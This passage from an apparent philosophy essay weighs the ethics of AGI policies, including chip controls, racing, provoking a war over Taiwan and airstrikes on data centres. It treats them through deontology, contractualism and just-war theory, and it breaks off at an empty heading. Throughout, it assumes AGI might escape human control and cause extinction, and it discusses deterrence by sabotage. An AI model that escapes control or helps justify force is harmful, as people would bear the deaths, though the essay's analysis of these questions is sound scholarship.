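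Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill have replied that no reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which $100 spent on reducing AI risk saves only 0.001 lives. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, consider this overconfident, because attempts to prevent disasters can backfire. Cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence, for example, and research meant to prevent pandemics could help someone make a weapon. Greaves and MacAskill's reply is more convincing for technical safety research, which gives a rival little to fear, than for a crash programme backed by chip controls.

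Kollin and colleagues propose "bracketing", which means setting aside the people for whom it is unclear what would be best and deciding by the effects on the rest. Bracketing does not clearly count against the policy, because it is unclear whether the policy is good or bad even for the people of Taiwan. The war would clearly harm those it killed, but the people of Taiwan would also die in an AGI catastrophe, and the policy's effect on that risk has no clear direction. If half of the 200,000 war dead were Taiwanese, the policy would add about 0.013 percentage points to an average resident's chance of dying in a war. Its effect on the same person's chance of dying from AGI could be anywhere from a fall of 0.1 points to a rise of 0.08.

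The proposal can avoid this result by bracketing periods of time instead of whole people, which Kollin and colleagues allow. The near-term harm then counts and the later effect is ignored. But if it is also unclear whether the policy makes war more or less likely, as some arguments about deterrence suggest, bracketing gives no guidance.

The case for cluelessness is even stronger if some consequences are ones nobody has thought of. DiGiovanni (2026), in an essay also called *Cluelessness*, argues that impartial concern for all consequences then never favours one act over another. Some critics reply that unknown effects should cancel out. He answers that not knowing whether these effects are good or bad is no reason to think they balance exactly, and that each newly discovered effect tends to change what people should expect of those still unknown. Other critics say that a best guess is worth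 following if human judgement is even slightly better than chance. DiGiovanni thinks nobody has evidence that judgement about the whole future is that good.

DiGiovanni may be right about the whole future, but the running example counts only the 8 billion people now alive, and most of the relevant events would happen within their lifetimes. Forecasters have some track record over that time span, though they have repeatedly underestimated AI. A rough best guess about deaths by 2050 is easier to defend than one about the next billion years. DiGiovanni also accepts that cluelessness about total consequences leaves other values intact, such as honesty and compassion. A government that could not tell whether the policy would help humanity could still ask whether it is permissible to put these particular people in danger.

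### The precautionary principle

Many officials would turn to the precautionary principle here. The best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, is that governments should not put off cost-effective protection against a threat of serious or irreversible damage merely because the science is uncertain.

Supporters of the policy can appeal to this principle because an AGI catastrophe would be as serious and irreversible as anything could be, and the policy's expected death toll is low. Opponents can make the same appeal about a war between nuclear powers. The principle was a useful answer to polluters who wanted proof before they would change anything, because the precaution cost money and the danger came only from the pollution. Here the precaution against one disaster may cause the other.

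A stronger version of the precautionary principle forbids any activity that might cause a catastrophe until somebody shows that it is safe. It forbids risking war over Taiwan, but it also forbids building AGI, in China and the United States alike. Nor does it allow a government to enforce a ban on AGI by threatening to bomb a nuclear power's data centres, because that isn't safe either. Applied consistently, it allows only measures that lower one danger without raising the other, such as a verified agreement. If no such measure is available, it forbids every action a government might take, and it permits inaction only on the assumption that harm from inaction matters less than harm from action.

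Requiring precaution against whichever disaster is worse would avoid the deadlock. The policy would then pass if it lowered AGI risk, since extinction is worse than even a nuclear war. But this requirement is a form of the maxmin rule, and we would still have to judge which choice makes the worse disaster more likely.

### Waiting for evidence

A government that can't tell which theory is right might wait until it can. DiGiovanni mentions that saving resources for a clearer time might be defensible even under deep uncertainty. The value of waiting depends on what the government would learn and what it would lose in the meantime.

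In the earlier example, the policy lowers AGI risk by 0.1 points if the argument for it is right and raises it by 0.08 if the argument is wrong. A government that waits a year adopts the policy only if the evidence then favours it. If that evidence is conclusive and the argument has a 50 percent chance of being right, waiting lowers the risk by an expected 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 points, five times the 0.01 from acting now. The last column of the table shows how much of the policy's effect must remain after the delay for waiting to be better. These calculations omit the war deaths, which are too few to change the results.

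| Chance the argument is right | Evidence after a year | Acting now | Waiting, if delay costs nothing | Effect that must survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Conclusive | 0.010 points | 0.050 points | 20% |
| 50% | Right 70% of the time | 0.010 points | 0.023 points | 43% |
| 90% | Conclusive | 0.082 points | 0.090 points | 91% |

Waiting is most valuable when a government is unsure and about to learn a lot. A government that is already fairly confident should wait only if delay would do almost no harm.

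Evidence about AI arrives quickly, since researchers can test whether their control methods still work on each new generation of models. Relations between the two governments can also change within months, as their talks on AI in 2026 showed.

But some evidence comes only from acting. *The Learning Trap* describes a simulation in which agents can choose a safe option worth exactly zero or any of ten projects of unknown value, about half of them harmful. An agent gets feedback only on projects it tries, so one that always chooses the safe option never learns which projects are good. Similarly, Washington can't fully learn how Beijing would respond to tighter chip controls without tightening some. But the simulated agents have 500 turns and can drop a bad project, while a government might not get another chance after a war. This favours small, reversible steps, such as a temporary rule on one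 class of chip.

The permanence of war deaths is a strong reason to wait before doing anything that could cause them, but extinction is permanent too, so irreversibility doesn't automatically favour delay. Export controls achieve less once a rival has stockpiled chips or built its own factories, and an agreement may get harder to reach as each side invests more in AGI and comes to fear the other. A government that waits while its own companies keep developing AGI lets the race continue, which carries different risks from a pause that both countries observe.

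### Treating an unknown risk as zero

Sceptics sometimes leave the danger from AGI out of the calculation because nobody can measure it, and supporters of racing sometimes do the same with nuclear escalation. Leaving a danger out amounts to giving it a probability of zero, which is a very confident estimate. As Ord and colleagues point out, even an argument that a disaster is impossible shows this only if the argument is sound.

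Suppose a sceptic is 90 percent sure that the policy would make no difference to AGI risk, and gives a 10 percent chance to its lowering that risk by 0.1 percentage points. The expected reduction is 0.01 percentage points, or 800,000 lives. Suppose also that a supporter is 90 percent sure that a war over Taiwan would stay conventional, and otherwise accepts the earlier allowance for nuclear escalation. The policy's expected death toll is then about 21,000 instead of 6,000. Neither can treat the less likely outcome as having zero expected effect just because so little is known.

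The sceptic should also include the possibility that the policy could make an AGI catastrophe more likely. If a 0.1-point rise and a 0.1-point fall each have a 10 percent chance, and the chance of no effect is 80 percent, the expected change in AGI risk is zero. The government should then reject the policy because it risks war deaths.

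## Whether causing war deaths is worse than failing to prevent AGI harm

The calculations so far count deaths that a policy causes the same as deaths it fails to prevent, but few people think about killing that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) gives the standard example of a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing a healthy one and transplanting his organs. Nearly everyone condemns the surgeon, although four more people would live. If governments face a similar constraint, the policy in the running example may be wrong even though it averts 8 million expected deaths and causes only 6,000.

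### Doing harm and allowing it

In 1975 the philosopher James Rachels argued that killing is no worse in itself than letting someone die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* recounts his example of two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him to drown. Jones seems as bad as Smith, so Rachels concluded that other factors must explain why killings are usually worse.

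Warren Quinn replied that the two men can be equally wicked even if killing is harder to justify than letting someone die. The police may enter a home for reasons that would not excuse a neighbour, yet a police break-in without a good reason is at least as bad as a neighbour's. Quinn's point applies to AGI policy because ministers who adopt the policy would have a good reason, but it may not be good enough to justify risking war deaths.

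Quinn also explains why killing should need a stronger reason. If others could kill a person whenever they stood to gain more than that person would lose, people's bodies would in effect belong to the community. Frances Howard-Snyder objects that many other rules, including arbitrary ones, would also give people some say over their bodies. Fiona Woollard answers that people need both protection from others' intrusions and permission not to put their bodies at everyone's service.

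Most people accept some killing to save more lives. They think a bystander may turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. But the trolley was already going to kill somebody, whereas the policy creates a danger of war that is separate from the danger of AGI. The policy is closer to a case Frances Kamm describes, in which a driver taking five people to hospital for an antidote can get there in time only by running over a healthy person in the road. Kamm thinks the driver must not do this, and most people would probably agree.

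### When somebody else starts the war

A government that races to build AGI, or cuts off a rival's chips, does not itself kill anyone. If China invades Taiwan in response, China's leaders have chosen to. Many deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong even when they lead to the best result, think this intervening choice makes a large moral difference. *Deontological Ethics* describes one such view, on which a man may drive terrorists to where they will kill a policeman if they would otherwise kill his family, but may not shoot the policeman himself.

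The driver still needs a very good reason. Someone who knew the terrorists' plan and drove them for the fare would share the blame for the murder. Likewise, a government that adopts a policy its own analysts expect to make an invasion more likely is partly responsible if the invasion happens, though probably less so than if it had done the killing itself.

How much blame a state bears for provoking a war depends on what it was entitled to do. If a witness testifies against a gang and the gang burns down her neighbour's house, hardly anyone would blame the witness. A government that stops selling its own chips can compare itself to her. The comparison is weaker for a government seeking the power to disarm its rival, because the rival then has a real reason to be afraid. The two sides would probably disagree about which description fits. Greitens and colleagues, in their study of a war over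 Taiwan, do not specify what starts the war, but they expect countries to differ about who was at fault.

China's choice also does not account for all the killing. About half of the losses in that study are Chinese personnel, and American and Taiwanese forces would inflict most of those Chinese losses. If the United States joined the war, it would be killing people directly and would need to justify using force as well as the AGI policy. The same is true of a state that bombs a data centre to enforce a ban.

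If Washington holds back and a Chinese laboratory loses control of its AGI, the laboratory will have caused the disaster and Washington will have failed to prevent it. Anyone who discounts war deaths because Beijing would be responsible for them should discount deaths from the AGI disaster for the same reason.

Some policies could make war more likely by removing a protection. Moving chip production to Arizona, for example, might leave Washington less willing to defend Taiwan. Philosophers disagree about when removing a protection causes harm and when it merely allows it. A man who pulls away a firefighter's net as his enemy falls towards it seems to kill him, but a doctor who disconnects one patient from a respirator to save five others seems only to let that patient die. Jeff McMahan argues that withdrawing protection merely allows harm if the person withdrawing it also provided it, and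 if the protection either needs continued effort or has not yet begun to work. By this test, withdrawing America's protection of Taiwan seems merely to allow harm, since America provides it and has to keep doing so. Taiwan could fairly reply that it planned its own defence around that protection.

### Intended and foreseen deaths

A second distinction, the doctrine of double effect, concerns what a person intends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates it with two bombers. The terror bomber kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, while the tactical bomber attacks a military target and foresees that civilians will die. According to the doctrine, a reason that justifies causing deaths as a side effect may not justify causing the same deaths as a means.

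The war deaths in the running example are side effects. An American lead in AGI would be just as useful if Beijing never attacked, and its supporters would be glad if nobody died. Threats of force differ in whether they depend on killing people. A state that threatens to destroy a data centre could warn the staff to leave, because it wants to destroy the computers. A threat to destroy cities works only because it would kill the people in them, so a state that carried it out would be acting as a terror bomber.

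Critics think the doctrine is too easy to exploit, since officials can describe almost any death as a side effect of pursuing a good end. The doctrine also does not excuse every foreseen death. The tactical bomber still needs a target important enough to justify the civilian deaths, and a government that risks a war likewise needs a benefit large enough to justify the deaths the war could cause.

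### A state that builds dangerous AGI

Both distinctions seem to favour restraint, because the policy might cause a war while inaction only fails to prevent a catastrophe. But if a government builds an AGI that escapes control and kills people, it has done harm too. Woollard argues that how the distinction between doing and allowing harm applies to the designers and users of machines depends partly on norms that don't yet exist. Even so, a state that knowingly released an unsafe system could hardly claim it had merely let people die.

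The distinction between causing deaths and failing to prevent them can change the verdict on racing. In an earlier version of the running example, racing had a 1.1 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe that a careless rival would have caused, and a 1 percent chance of causing one itself. It would avert 88 million expected deaths and cause 80 million, so expected value favours racing by 8 million lives. But anyone who thinks causing a death is more than about 1.1 times as bad as failing to prevent one should reject it. Most people who accept the distinction would give it far more weight.

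The distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it can also fail as an objection to a policy that risks war. Suppose a government reduces AGI risk by testing its own AGI for longer, and the delay tempts a rival to attack. The government may then cause deaths whether or not it delays, so any extra weight given to deaths it causes applies to both options.

The philosopher Hanna discusses a poisoner who put poison in a teapot in the morning and, in the afternoon, can still warn the man who will drink from it. A government whose unsafe AGI programme is already under way is in a similar position. The poisoner seems obliged to warn the man even if she could save five strangers from drowning instead, which suggests that a state has a stronger duty to stop its own dangerous AGI than a rival's. But if an unconscious person were blocking the only road to the teapot, she would not be allowed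 to drive over them to give the warning, even if it would save five people from the poison. A state's duty to stop its own dangerous AGI therefore does not give it permission to start a war.

### How many lives could justify it

Absolutists think that no benefit can justify killing an innocent person. Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", which applies literally in a debate about human extinction. Threshold deontologists think that such prohibitions no longer hold when the consequences of obeying them are bad enough. They might forbid torturing an innocent person to save two others but permit it to save a thousand.

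The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a simple way to model such a view. If killing one person is justified only when it saves at least 1,000, each killing counts as much as 1,000 deaths the agent fails to prevent. The table shows the policy, which averts 8 million expected deaths, under several such weights.

| Weight of each death caused | Weighted war deaths, conventional war | Weighted war deaths, with nuclear escalation |
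|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 156,000 |
| 50 | 300,000 | 7.8 million |
| 1,000 | 6 million | 156 million |
| 10,000 | 60 million | 1.6 billion |

The policy passes if the war stays conventional and the weight is below 1,333. If we allow for nuclear escalation as before, the weight must be below about 51. Someone who considers provoking an invasion morally equivalent to killing could reasonably use a weight of 1,000, and whether they accepted the policy would then depend on their beliefs about escalation.

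A threshold deontologist has to consider the probability of success as well as what is at stake. Extinction would kill 40,000 times as many people as the war, which would exceed most thresholds. If the threshold deontologist ignored the expected numbers and looked only at the stakes, even a one in a trillion chance of preventing extinction could override the duty not to kill, which would bring back fanaticism.

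Nobody has given a convincing reason for putting the threshold at any particular number, and a sharp one leads to strange results. Larry Alexander points out that if the threshold is 1,000 lives and only 999 people are in danger, it may become permissible to endanger one more person so that the threshold is met and an innocent person can be killed to save them all. A sliding threshold, lower for lesser wrongs, seems more reasonable. Under it, a government would need to prevent less harm to justify provoking a rival than to justify bombing one, though the exact amount would remain unspecified in both cases.

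### When the killing is only probable

A rule against every act that might kill an innocent person would be unworkable, because it would forbid even driving a friend to the airport. A deontologist could instead permit acts whose chance of killing someone is below a limit, perhaps 0.1 percent. The policy exceeds that limit, because it has a 3 percent chance of causing a war.

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith found a problem with such limits. Two skiers are about to set off separate avalanches, each of which will kill ten people, and a marksman can prevent this only by shooting them. He may shoot a skier who means to kill, but not one who is unaware of the danger. Suppose each skier has an independent 4 percent chance of being unaware, and the limit on that risk is 5 percent. The marksman may shoot either skier, but he may not shoot both, because the chance that at least one is unaware is 7.84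 percent.

The 200 export rules discussed earlier lead to the same difficulty. Each raises the chance of war by 0.015 percentage points, well under a limit of 0.1 percent, so a government could adopt them one at a time until together they made up the forbidden policy.

David Enoch and two colleagues suggest applying the limit to each possible victim's risk, rather than to the chance that anyone dies. Michael Huemer objects that this can favour spreading danger widely. Under a limit of 0.1 percent, a government could expose all 8 billion people to separate risks of 0.09 percent, which would kill about 7.2 million of them, but could not expose one person to a risk of 0.11 percent.

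In *In dubious battle*, Lazar considers a threshold like the criminal courts' "beyond a reasonable doubt" and finds its problems insurmountable. As an alternative, he examines building deontological rules into decision theory. For example, killing an innocent person could score −1,000, while saving lives could never score more than 100, however many people it saved. Killing for certain would always be wrong, but some risk of killing could be permissible. A 0.1 percent chance of preventing extinction would score at most 0.1, and a 3 percent chance of killing even one person would score −30, so this scoring rules the policy out by a wide margin. But it also makes saving all of humanity worth at most a tenth as much as avoiding one killing, which few people could believe.

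Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill worry that if causing harm is especially hard to justify, perhaps everyone should do as little as possible, because almost everything people do will cause some unforeseeable harm in the distant future. Charlotte Unruh replies that it matters whether an act raises anyone's risk of harm, given what is known beforehand. Unlike most everyday acts, the policy does, and officials can say in advance whose risk it raises.

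### Adding up small chances

The figure of 8 million deaths averted comes from adding up a one-in-a-thousand reduction in the risk of death for each of 8 billion people. Some philosophers reject adding up small individual benefits in this way. *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran 2025) describes a bystander who can stop a driverless train before it hits an unconscious man, but stopping it will make all the passengers late. On this view, she should stop the train however many passengers there are, because no single passenger suffers the combined inconvenience, so none has a complaint as strong as the man's.

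Curran applies the idea to a philanthropist, Arthur, who can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients. He could instead fund AI safety research that halves a one-in-a-million risk to a country of 100 million people. The research would save 50 lives in expectation, but each citizen's chance of survival would rise by only one in two million, while each patient would almost certainly be saved by the treatment. Curran concludes that Arthur should pay for the treatment.

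Many opponents of aggregation allow some adding up of harms across people. They might save ten people from quadriplegia rather than one from death, because the harms are fairly close in severity. Curran uses a test, based on the work of Alex Voorhoeve, in which one person's complaint counts against another's only if the first would be permitted to refuse to bear the loss to spare the second. For example, someone who sees a child choking across the road must help, despite a very small risk of being hit by a car. Tiny risks of death therefore do not count against near-certain death, however many people face those risks.

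This reasoning seriously challenges longtermism, the view that people today should give great weight to the far future. Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* concludes that the two are largely incompatible. Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* concludes that contractualism favors donating to the Against Malaria Foundation. But the running example gives each person 2,000 times the benefit that Arthur's research does and threatens nobody with certain death, so it needs its own calculation.

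### The civilian and the soldier

Contractualists judge a policy by whether its supporters could justify it to each person it affects. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends an "ex ante" version, based on people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* defines the right action under this view as the one that satisfies the strongest individual claim, where each person's claim depends on how much a policy improves or worsens their prospects.

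In the running example, everyone alive gains 0.1 percentage points of survival from the lower risk of AGI catastrophe. Suppose the war would kill 50,000 of Taiwan's 23 million civilians. A typical civilian's added risk is

0.03 × 50,000 ÷ 23,000,000 = 0.0065 percent.

The gain is about 15 times the added risk, so the policy makes the civilian safer. Now suppose the war would also kill 50,000 members of a force of 200,000. A soldier's added risk is

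0.03 × 50,000 ÷ 200,000 = 0.75 percent.

On balance, the policy makes the soldier 0.65 percentage points more likely to die. It raises the overall risk of death for anyone who would have more than a 1 in 30 chance of dying if the war came.

Taiwan's actual force is somewhat larger. The Taipei Times (2025) described a defence ministry report that put it at 215,000 after 2014, with a rise of 3,000 since 2023, while TaiwanPlus' *Military Headcount Up by 10,000 as Recruitment Exceeds Targets* gives nearly 230,000. Reservists could change the result more. According to Domino Theory's *How Many Reserves Does Taiwan Really Have*, Taiwan could mobilise almost 2 million, of whom about 700,000 left service recently enough to qualify for regular training.

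| Force that shares 50,000 deaths | Chance of dying if war comes | Added risk from the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000, as in the example | 25% | 0.75% |
| 230,000 on active duty | 22% | 0.65% |
| 930,000, with recent reservists | 5.4% | 0.16% |
| 2.23 million, with all reservists | 2.2% | 0.07% |

In the last row even the average soldier gains from the policy. But an infantryman on a landing beach would face far more danger than a clerk. Taiwan Security Monitor reports that shortages of personnel are worst in infantry and armoured units, so the most dangerous work may fall on relatively few people. The study's figure of 50,000 is for casualties. If only a third of them die, the average soldier's added risk of death in a force of 230,000 is about 0.22 percent, still more than twice the gain.

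Some civilians have a complaint too. Suppose that one war in twenty goes nuclear, as before, and that a family lives beside a base that any nuclear exchange would destroy. The policy adds 0.03 × 0.05, or 0.15 percentage points, to their risk, which is more than they gain.

An ex ante contractualist who never adds up complaints should therefore reject the policy. The soldier's loss is 6.5 times as large as anyone else's gain, and it makes no difference that 8 billion people gain and only 200,000 soldiers lose. It also makes no difference that Beijing would have chosen to invade, because death is just as great a loss to the soldier either way.

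Someone who accepts partial aggregation can reach the opposite conclusion. A person could surely refuse to accept a 0.1 percent risk of death to spare a stranger a 0.65 percent risk, so the smaller complaints count by Curran's test, and together they greatly outweigh the soldiers'. This view seems more reasonable when the risks are so close. It would not justify a policy that lowered AGI risk by only one in 10 million, because the soldier's loss would then be about 75,000 times anyone's gain and even the typical civilian would be worse off.

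The policy may be unfair even if each person gains from it. Sven Ove Hansson thinks exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A Taiwanese civilian and a civilian in Ohio both gain from the policy, but the one in Ohio faces almost none of the danger.

### If the war comes

"Ex post" contractualists object that improving people's chances does little to justify a policy to those it ends up killing. If the war comes, many civilians will almost certainly die, and each would have this complaint against the policy. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* adds that the ex ante view cannot explain why the victims of a permitted risk should receive compensation.

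On the ex post view, people's complaints depend on what happens to them, with a discount for how unlikely it is. Each of the 200,000 war dead has a complaint that counts at 3 percent of its full strength. If the government does not adopt the policy, each of 8 billion people has a complaint against extinction that counts at 0.1 percent. Each war death complaint is therefore 30 times as strong as each extinction complaint, so this view also rejects the policy unless it allows some aggregation.

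The ex post comparison would rule out the policy even if the policy made everyone safer. Suppose the war's 200,000 deaths would fall evenly on all Taiwanese civilians. Each would face about 0.026 percentage points more risk from war and 0.1 points less from AGI, yet the ex post comparison would be the same. It is hard to defend forbidding a policy for the sake of people who all have reason to want it.

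Curran points out that catastrophic risks tend to affect everyone or no one. Arthur cannot tell the ten patients that he is letting them die to save fifty others, because he is almost certain that his research will save nobody. Similarly, supporters of the AGI policy cannot claim that it will save 8 million people, nor can opponents claim that it will kill 6,000, since there is a 97% chance that it would not cause a war.

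In *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, Francis (2024) argues against the most popular versions of both views, and thinks that preventing a small risk to many people should sometimes come first. That fits how most people would judge a danger to all of humanity, even if they would never let someone die to prevent a train delay.

### Identified and statistical victims

The ex ante view can give more protection to people whom officials can identify. Suppose that the 50,000 civilian deaths would all occur in one coastal district of 50,000 people, but nobody knows which. Each Taiwanese civilian's added risk is then 0.0065 percent, and each gains from the policy. If an intelligence officer discovers which district it is, its residents' added risk becomes 3 percent and the policy can no longer be justified to them, although the expected number of deaths has not changed. The view therefore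 gives a government that wants to adopt the policy a reason not to find out which district is at risk.

*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints by objective risk rather than by people's ignorance. If the enemy had already chosen where to land, the residents there would have a strong complaint even before anyone knew who they were. This proposal is sensible but difficult to apply to AGI. Whether the first AGI would escape control may already depend on facts about machine learning that nobody understands. If so, much of the estimated risk is ignorance rather than objective chance.

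The victims of extinction would be easier to identify in advance than the war dead, although people usually think of the war dead as the identified victims and those who would die from AGI as the statistical ones. Extinction would kill everyone, so officials could name all its victims from a census, but nobody could say in advance which 50,000 Taiwanese soldiers would die. If identifiable victims deserved priority, that would support the policy. A better reason to give the soldiers special weight is that they bear far more of the risk than anyone else, whether or not officials know their names.

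### People who do not exist yet

These comparisons leave out future generations, whose complaints are harder to make sense of. Derek Parfit considered a woman who can either have a child now, with a hard life that is still worth living, or wait and have a different child with a better life. If she does not wait, her child cannot say that waiting would have been better for them, because then they would never have existed.

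The subjects of a lasting dictatorship would be in the same position as that child, because a war or an AGI policy would change who is born. If humanity became extinct, there would be nobody to complain. A theory based on individual complaints therefore can't easily give future people any claim against the soldier. Curran assumes that future people do have ordinary claims, to show that those claims would still be very weak when a policy barely improves each person's prospects.

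Ex post contractualists may be able to partly avoid the problem by comparing positions rather than particular people. They can ask how badly off the worst-off person in 2150 would be under each policy, whoever that turned out to be. They could then object to a lasting dictatorship on behalf of its future subjects, but not to extinction on behalf of later generations, since no one would be left to occupy the position.

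## When force may be used to prevent a future danger

Using force to stop AGI is harder to justify than racing to build it, because it could require a state to attack a country that had attacked nobody. A government that races to build AGI may provoke a war, but it does not plan to start one.

### Yudkowsky's proposal

The best-known proposal to use force against AI development comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Yudkowsky replied in TIME that six months was far too little. He expects everyone on Earth to die if anyone builds a superhuman AI under anything like present conditions, so he wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, he argued, the members should "be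 willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also argued that they should put preventing extinction by AI ahead of preventing a full nuclear exchange, and accept some risk of such an exchange.

Some readers took this as a call for nuclear attacks. Two days later Yudkowsky explained that he meant conventional strikes, and that the nuclear risk came from the target's possible retaliation. He supports the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He also conceded that most international agreements bind only the states that sign them, so an alliance that threatened outsiders would be extraordinary. As a precedent, he cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor. He did not expect governments to adopt his plan.

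Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He argues that such attacks are useless as well as wrong, because other companies would continue the same work. In his view, only a worldwide ban could succeed, and states would have to back it with force that people could predict and avoid, as they avoid prison by paying their taxes. If North Korea, which has around 50 nuclear bombs, stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he thinks the United States and China should tell it to shut the site down and, if diplomacy failed, destroy the site with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, but would accept the risk.

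*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) turns a similar idea into a draft treaty. It allows narrowly targeted airstrikes after all diplomacy has failed, and requires them to stop once the danger has gone. The treaty makes the threat of force explicit so that it will also deter governments that think superintelligence would benefit them.

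The comparison with tax law is only partly convincing. A taxpayer lives under a government with courts and, in a democracy, a vote, while a country that never signed the treaty would face an ultimatum from stronger states. But Yudkowsky is right that a clear threat is safer than a vague one. He cites the view that Hitler invaded Poland partly because he read Britain's polite diplomatic warnings as weakness.

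### Brinkmanship and the certainty of doom

Critics called the proposal nuclear brinkmanship and asked people to imagine the roles reversed. If Xi Jinping gave Washington six months to dismantle OpenAI or see its data centres bombed, the United States would almost certainly refuse. It would suspect a bluff and fear that giving in would invite further ultimatums. It might also hide its data centres and develop AI faster. China would then have to back down or bomb a nuclear power, and its threat would not have made AGI any less likely.

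Yudkowsky's threat would come from a coalition, which makes it more believable against North Korea. It would be much less believable against China or Russia. He also holds that threatening force is morally not very different from using it. On that view, a government can't excuse the threat by saying it never expects to carry it out.

Critics also said that the plan makes sense only for someone nearly certain of doom, and few experts are. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly bad. Whether the plan needs near-certainty depends on how much a strike would achieve. Suppose that bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country has a 10 percent chance of starting a nuclear exchange that kills 200 million people, or 20 million expected deaths. If the data centre had a 5 percent chance of causing extinction, and bombing it removed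 that danger completely, the strike would avert 400 million expected deaths, so expected value would favour it even though extinction was unlikely.

But a strike would probably just delay AGI, since the target could rebuild and others could continue. Suppose it removed only a hundredth of the danger:

| Chance of extinction without the strike | Chance after the strike | Expected deaths averted | Expected deaths from nuclear war |
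|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.95% | 4 million | 20 million |
| 95% | 94.05% | 76 million | 20 million |

Someone who thinks doom is nearly certain can thus justify a strike that barely helps, while someone who shares the typical researcher's view needs one that removes at least a twentieth of the danger. People with the lower estimate also have more reason to try something else first. If enough governments feared AI so much that they agreed on Yudkowsky's ban, they could also cut off the chip supply of a country outside the agreement and spend heavily on safety research. Those measures would leave less danger for a strike to prevent.

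### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose threatening only sabotage, and only against a bid for dominance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) compare it to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because neither would survive the retaliation.

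Sabotage that kills nobody is much easier to justify than an airstrike, but it may be harder to use as a deterrent. In nuclear deterrence, a government threatens to respond to an attack, and everyone can see when an attack has happened. Sabotage would be a response to research, so each government must judge when a rival's ordinary AI development has become a bid for dominance. American companies release more capable models every few months, and Beijing could decide that any of them crossed the line. If the two governments drew that line in different places, one could carry out sabotage it considered justified and the other could see it as an unprovoked attack.

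*Superintelligence Strategy* treats preventive action as a serious possibility, and compares a state that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Burdette and Demelash, researchers at RAND, are more doubtful. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they examine what might tempt a state to attack a rival's AGI programme. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) places the two works at opposite ends of the range of opinion about how likely such a conflict is. If the RAND researchers are right, racing to build AGI is less likely to provoke a strike than its critics fear.

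The RAND research found that the chance of an attack depends heavily on what leaders believe about AGI. The newsletter Import AI concludes that experts who persuade a government that AGI could overturn the balance of power may make that government more careful with its own systems, but also more willing to attack someone else's. Keeping leaders ignorant would be a poor solution, because they might then ignore the danger of losing control of AGI.

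Some writers would replace the threats altogether. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that the United States could make preventive war less likely by convincing its rivals that it would not use advanced AI to dominate them. Even a modest rise in their confidence might be enough to stop them from attacking. No one would die if this worked, but a rival that expects AGI to bring total dominance may not believe any promise about how its owner will behave.

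### The just-war tests

Just-war theory is a long tradition of thought about when a state may go to war and how it may fight. As The Daily Signal's *Pope Leo, AI, and Just War Theory* (2026) recounts, Thomas Aquinas required a legitimate authority, a just cause and a right intention. Later thinkers, including Vitoria and Grotius, developed the requirements of proportionality, a reasonable chance of success and last resort. The article disputes the pope's view that the theory is outdated, and argues that it still applies to new weapons, including AI. Like much writing on AI and just war, it discusses AI as a means of fighting, but the older debate about preventive war is the best guide to whether AI could be a reason to start a war.

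A *just cause* for war is usually a wrong that the target is committing or about to commit. A state that built AGI to dominate the world would be fairly close to an ordinary aggressor, while one that built it carelessly would be more like someone who stores explosives in a block of flats. The neighbours may surely stop him, even by force if he refuses to listen, but he hasn't attacked them. A strike therefore fits the just war tradition better when the fear is deliberate domination than when it is accidental extinction, although extinction would be the greater harm.

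*Imminence* is harder to satisfy. An army about to invade moves troops and fuel to the border, where others can see them, but Yudkowsky thinks that a laboratory might cross a critical line without noticing. Katzke and Futerman observe that a strike meant to stop superintelligence has to come before the system exists. A government that waits for clear evidence of an imminent threat may therefore act too late, but if it strikes without that evidence, it could bomb a data centre that was training a harmless model.

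*Rethinking Preemption and Prevention* proposes that the right to use force should depend on certainty instead of imminence. A state could then act against a distant threat if it was sure enough that the threat would lead to an unjustified violation of rights. This seems to explain why imminence matters in ordinary cases, since an attack about to begin is usually more certain than one that might come in ten years. But it would not help advocates of strikes much, because hardly anyone can be certain that a particular AI project would end in disaster.

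*Last resort* requires states to try peaceful means first. The draft treaty accepts this, but it can be hard to say when diplomacy has failed, since negotiators can always propose another meeting. The philosopher Lango, who works on just-war principles for preventive action, points out that writers often invoke these principles without asking how to word them. No preventive strike will meet this requirement if "last resort" means that no alternative is left, but some might if it means that no remaining alternative has a reasonable chance of working in time.

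The *likelihood of success* is a problem for military strikes. Yudkowsky thinks that stopping 5 percent of AI research would save nobody and delay everyone's death only slightly. That is a good argument against individual violence, but it applies just as well to a state that bombs one data centre while dozens of others keep running. A strike could pass the test of likely success only if nearly every country with advanced chips had already joined the ban.

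### The case against preventive war

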